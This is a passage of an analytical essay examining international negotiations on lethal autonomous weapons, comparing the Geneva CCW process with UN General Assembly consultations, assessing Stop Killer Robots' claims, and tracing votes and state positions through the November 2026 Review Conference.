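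This complaint has the best evidence of any the coalition makes about Geneva, but it doesn't follow that rules for armed forces must also move to the General Assembly. States could in principle write the military rules in Geneva and deal with police use somewhere else. The coalition would object that the same sensors and software serve both purposes, and that a weapon banned in war but allowed at a border would still reduce people to data. That is a good reason to want one treaty, but that treaty would be larger and probably harder to agree on.

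### A treaty without the main military powers

In den Bosch made the central argument for patience at the New York meeting. The CCW's parties include all the major military powers, which he called an important difference from some other weapons treaties. He thought it better to take extra time to reach a consensus "with everybody on board" than to settle for a "relatively quick fix" with little support among the states that matter militarily. The coalition's 2026 paper argues instead that if some states will not join the effort, those that still value international law must go ahead without them.

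Campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Its supporters negotiated it outside the UN, with a deadline and decisions by vote. Human Rights Watch considers the process a success because it quickly produced a strong treaty. The treaty has a mixed record of restraining the countries that stayed out, which include China, Russia and the United States. The United States hardly used such mines for some thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, though in 2024 it decided to supply them to Ukraine. Russia has laid them in Ukraine on a large scale. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the Russian threat.

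Autonomous weapons look like a harder case than landmines. In den Bosch told delegates that many states, if not all, were deeply interested in some of the capabilities these weapons could offer, and governments are less willing to give up a future advantage than an old weapon they can do without. Violations would also be harder to spot than a mine in the ground, because a software change could let the same drone attack without an operator's approval.

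Other states besides Russia and the United States might also stay out of a breakaway treaty at first. If the 21 states meant what Australia said on their behalf, most of the European countries with larger armed forces, along with Japan and South Korea, would initially be reluctant to join. Some would probably join later, because the nine that want negotiations have no reason to wait forever. The coalition's plan therefore depends more on how long those nine will wait for the Geneva talks than on whether the 67 states outside the convention take part.

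However, negotiating within the CCW would not guarantee in den Bosch's "everybody on board." A CCW protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia could spend years weakening a text and then decline to join. The other parties would have accepted a narrower agreement to keep Russia in the talks and gained nothing in return. Waiting is justified only if there is a realistic chance that at least some of the reluctant powers will accept binding limits, and their public statements give little sign of that.

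The argument resumed in November 2026, when the CCW parties again put off a decision on whether new rules would be binding. Some observers and former military officials said states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Speaking on the sidelines in Geneva, van Rooijen raised the issue of time, as she had in New York: "Delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk."

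## What the coalition said was achieved, and what followed

Stop Killer Robots wrote in its account of the New York meeting, *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, that all states had been able to take part for the first time, that delegates had discussed subjects the Geneva talks neglected, and that many states had argued for the two-tier approach. This is roughly right, though less of it was new than the coalition implied. The coalition ended by asking for another meeting in New York and a General Assembly resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026, but states granted neither request.

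### The claim of a first

The coalition said that all states could discuss the risks for the first time "in an inclusive and comprehensive manner". This is accurate about who was invited, since no earlier UN meeting solely on autonomous weapons had given every member state full participation. About half of the member states attended.

But the General Assembly, which includes the states outside the CCW, had been discussing the subject since at least 2022 and voted on it in 2023 and 2024. When it adopted the first resolution, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the text as a way to bring the issue "to the attention of all UN members".

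The coalition's claim therefore depends mostly on the word "comprehensive", and here it has a point. The consultations spent two days on a single subject, which allowed far more detail than the Assembly's First Committee can manage when it covers the whole of disarmament in a few weeks. In 2025 the committee adopted 63 draft resolutions and decisions and heard 471 statements in its thematic debates, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

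Shorter versions tended to omit the qualification. *‘Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable’*, an interview with van Rooijen by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, opens with the statement that member states had met in New York "for the first time to confront the challenge of regulating" these weapons. The states had already voted on the subject there twice. The coalition, Stop Killer Robots, had also omitted the qualification in November 2024, when it announced talks "including all states for the first time".

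### Human rights law and the two tiers

The coalition wrote that the meeting had focused on issues that received less attention in Geneva, naming international human rights law and international criminal law first. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers supports the general point, since 61 of the 83 contributions by states over the two days came outside the session on the Geneva expert group. The coalition did not mention that this wider discussion took place largely without the biggest military powers.

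The coalition referred to "many" states when discussing the two-tier approach, but gave no number and named none. Only 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's membership, spoke individually, so "many" can only mean many of those 39.

It also credited them with supporting "the ICRC's two-tier approach", a more specific claim because the ICRC's first tier includes weapons that target people. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was still complaining that states had not addressed such weapons. Many governments had accepted the idea of two tiers, but not necessarily the ICRC's view of what belongs in the first.

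A narrow first tier requires little of governments, because a treaty that prohibits only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law mostly repeats a rule states already accept. A ban on targeting people would go further, since it would cover weapons that might otherwise be lawful.

### Van Rooijen's own assessment

Van Rooijen was more cautious than her organisation. In the original UN News story, which Scoop republished, she said that consensus was beginning to emerge on a few key issues and called this a "huge improvement". The reporter then wrote, without quoting her, that there "is consensus" on two tiers. The reporter also wrote that it remained unsettled what exactly makes a weapon autonomous and how a law could require "meaningful human control". That passage appears between her remarks but isn't attributed to her.

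Her comment that "we are not yet negotiating" was more accurate than some of the UN's own coverage. The same story describes the meeting's goal as laying the groundwork for a binding agreement, although resolution 79/62 had not given the meeting that purpose. The caption to Sawaya's audio interview with her, published on 14 May, refers to continuing negotiations towards a legal framework, but no negotiations were taking place.

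She was blunter in June, telling Lennon in another UN News story, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, "We're not anywhere close to negotiating a text." But she called the rolling text by in den Bosch "really quite promising" and thought it could form the basis of negotiations, given enough "political will and political courage".

The most concrete progress she could point to came from Geneva, where in den Bosch had been working on his draft since before the New York meeting. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch gave the New York talks more credit. Lennon reports that she saw them as an important step forward and counted at least 120 countries "fully on board" with negotiating a new law. But the coalition had already cited more than 120 supporters during the meeting, so her figure doesn't show that the meeting won anyone over.

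### What the General Assembly did next

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly responded to the coalition's requests in resolution 80/57. It noted the May consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges", but set no date or place for these exchanges and asked nobody to organise them. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) had described resolution 79/62 as creating "a new forum under UN auspices". The forum met for two days, and the Assembly did not renew it.

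The resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the experts' set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not set 2026 or any other date for these to begin, or say whether their result should be binding. It also gave the experts no deadline, whereas the 2024 resolution had asked them to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The new resolution's preamble notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument and, in the same paragraph, his remark that the work in Geneva "is moving in the right direction". Human rights law also appears only in the preamble, where the Assembly affirms that it applies to autonomous weapons.

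On the same day, members adopted a resolution on a closely related subject, military uses of artificial intelligence, by 167 votes to 5. That resolution did set up informal exchanges between states, in Geneva.

In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), written after the committee vote in November, Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it mandated no further consultations. Austria and 30 co-sponsors had put the resolution forward, evidently to support the Geneva group while it finished its mandate.

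If the resolution's modest wording was also meant to win over the main opponents, it failed. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Twice as many states opposed it as a year earlier, and about half as many abstained. Belarus, North Korea and Russia again voted against, and Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them. The text directed the work to the CCW and called for more states to join the convention. Russia had asked for both but still opposed the text.

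Some governments had changed their positions considerably in two years. The table shows the 2023 committee vote, as reported in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the plenary votes of 2024 and 2025. A dash means that a state either voted in favour or did not vote.

| State | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | Against |
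| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Ukraine | – | Abstained | – |
| India | Against | Abstained | – |

The American vote is the most important change, but it may not reveal much about autonomous weapons in particular. According to the United Nations account of that day's session, the United States also opposed the resolution on military AI, another on AI in nuclear command systems, and two on preventing an arms race and building confidence in space. India moved in the other direction, from opposing the first resolution to appearing on neither list.

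The UN library's record of the resolution lists China and Russia among the additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, since one abstained and the other voted against.

The Assembly's First Committee adopted a further resolution on autonomous weapons in late October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary normally votes in December. The first three resolutions received between 156 and 164 votes in favour, so the committee result was typical. Support for having a resolution was already close to its maximum in 2023, and these votes can't show whether more states wanted a treaty.

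### How many states wanted negotiations

Counts of states that said they were ready to negotiate are better evidence. They rose quickly after the New York meeting, but campaigners and officials were counting different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations, using the Geneva draft |
| November 2025 | 46 | The same |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | The same |
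| August 2026 | 130 | A legally binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The 42 were the 39 CCW parties behind Brazil's joint statement and the three observer states that associated themselves with it. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them at the CCW's annual meeting on 12 November 2025. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) that the group included both countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that such weapons might harm most.

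That annual meeting otherwise reflected poorly on the convention. The parties had struggled to find a country willing to chair it, and they replaced the planned three-day agenda with half an hour of administrative decisions. Less than three weeks later, the General Assembly referred the issue of autonomous weapons back to the convention.

Stop Killer Robots said in a briefing that by August 2026 more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the Geneva draft, including 66 parties to the convention. It put the number in favour of a binding instrument at 130. Some governments that want a treaty may have no opinion on this draft, especially if they are outside the convention, and others may think it too weak.

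Human Rights Watch's figure of 76 in September appears to continue the August count of states ready to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the November 2026 Review Conference, counts support for a binding instrument instead, so the two figures don't show a gain of 22 states. The coalition had already counted 130 countries in support of such an instrument in August. Support had presumably not fallen by 32 in three months, so the 98 were probably the states that had taken this position at or for the conference.

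When France and Germany joined Brazil's statement in 2025, they said they were ready to negotiate, but did not commit to accepting a binding result. That difference turned out to be important. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from Politico's coverage that, at the Review Conference, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Neither had broken a promise, because the joint statement left them room to decide what kind of agreement they wanted.

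### From the final draft to the Review Conference

The Geneva experts finished their work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their text made some progress on the two problems that UN News had identified in May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, it describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

To reach agreement, the experts narrowed the text to humanitarian law and removed references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In New York, van Rooijen had called it a common principle that any lethal force must be traceable and explainable. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), she accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement. Human Rights Watch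 still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

The coalition wanted the Review Conference in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol to the CCW within one year. It had warned in August that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument" would be acceptable. The ICRC, with the support of Guterres and Pope Leo, also asked for binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

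Stanciuc, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, writes that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued informally to get round its veto. This obstruction was stronger evidence for the coalition's complaints about Geneva than anything that happened in May 2025. But two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States had also resisted binding rules. In the last hours, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

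Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. The convention's 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and a group of experts is to report back in 2028. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the parties had settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He expected the process to work out which weapons humanitarian law could forbid and which it could regulate, so some form of the two-tier approach survived.

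The experts' 2021 mandate had used the same verb, but the task was now the instrument itself rather than possible measures or elements. That is real progress, but slow after five years. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the result left open whether future measures would be binding. The experts could therefore spend two years on a text that turns out to be voluntary, and any party could still block its adoption.

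Stop Killer Robots called the result "a watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding treaty. Van Rooijen also objected to the time it would take, saying that armed forces were already using this technology in combat, including AI for targeting.
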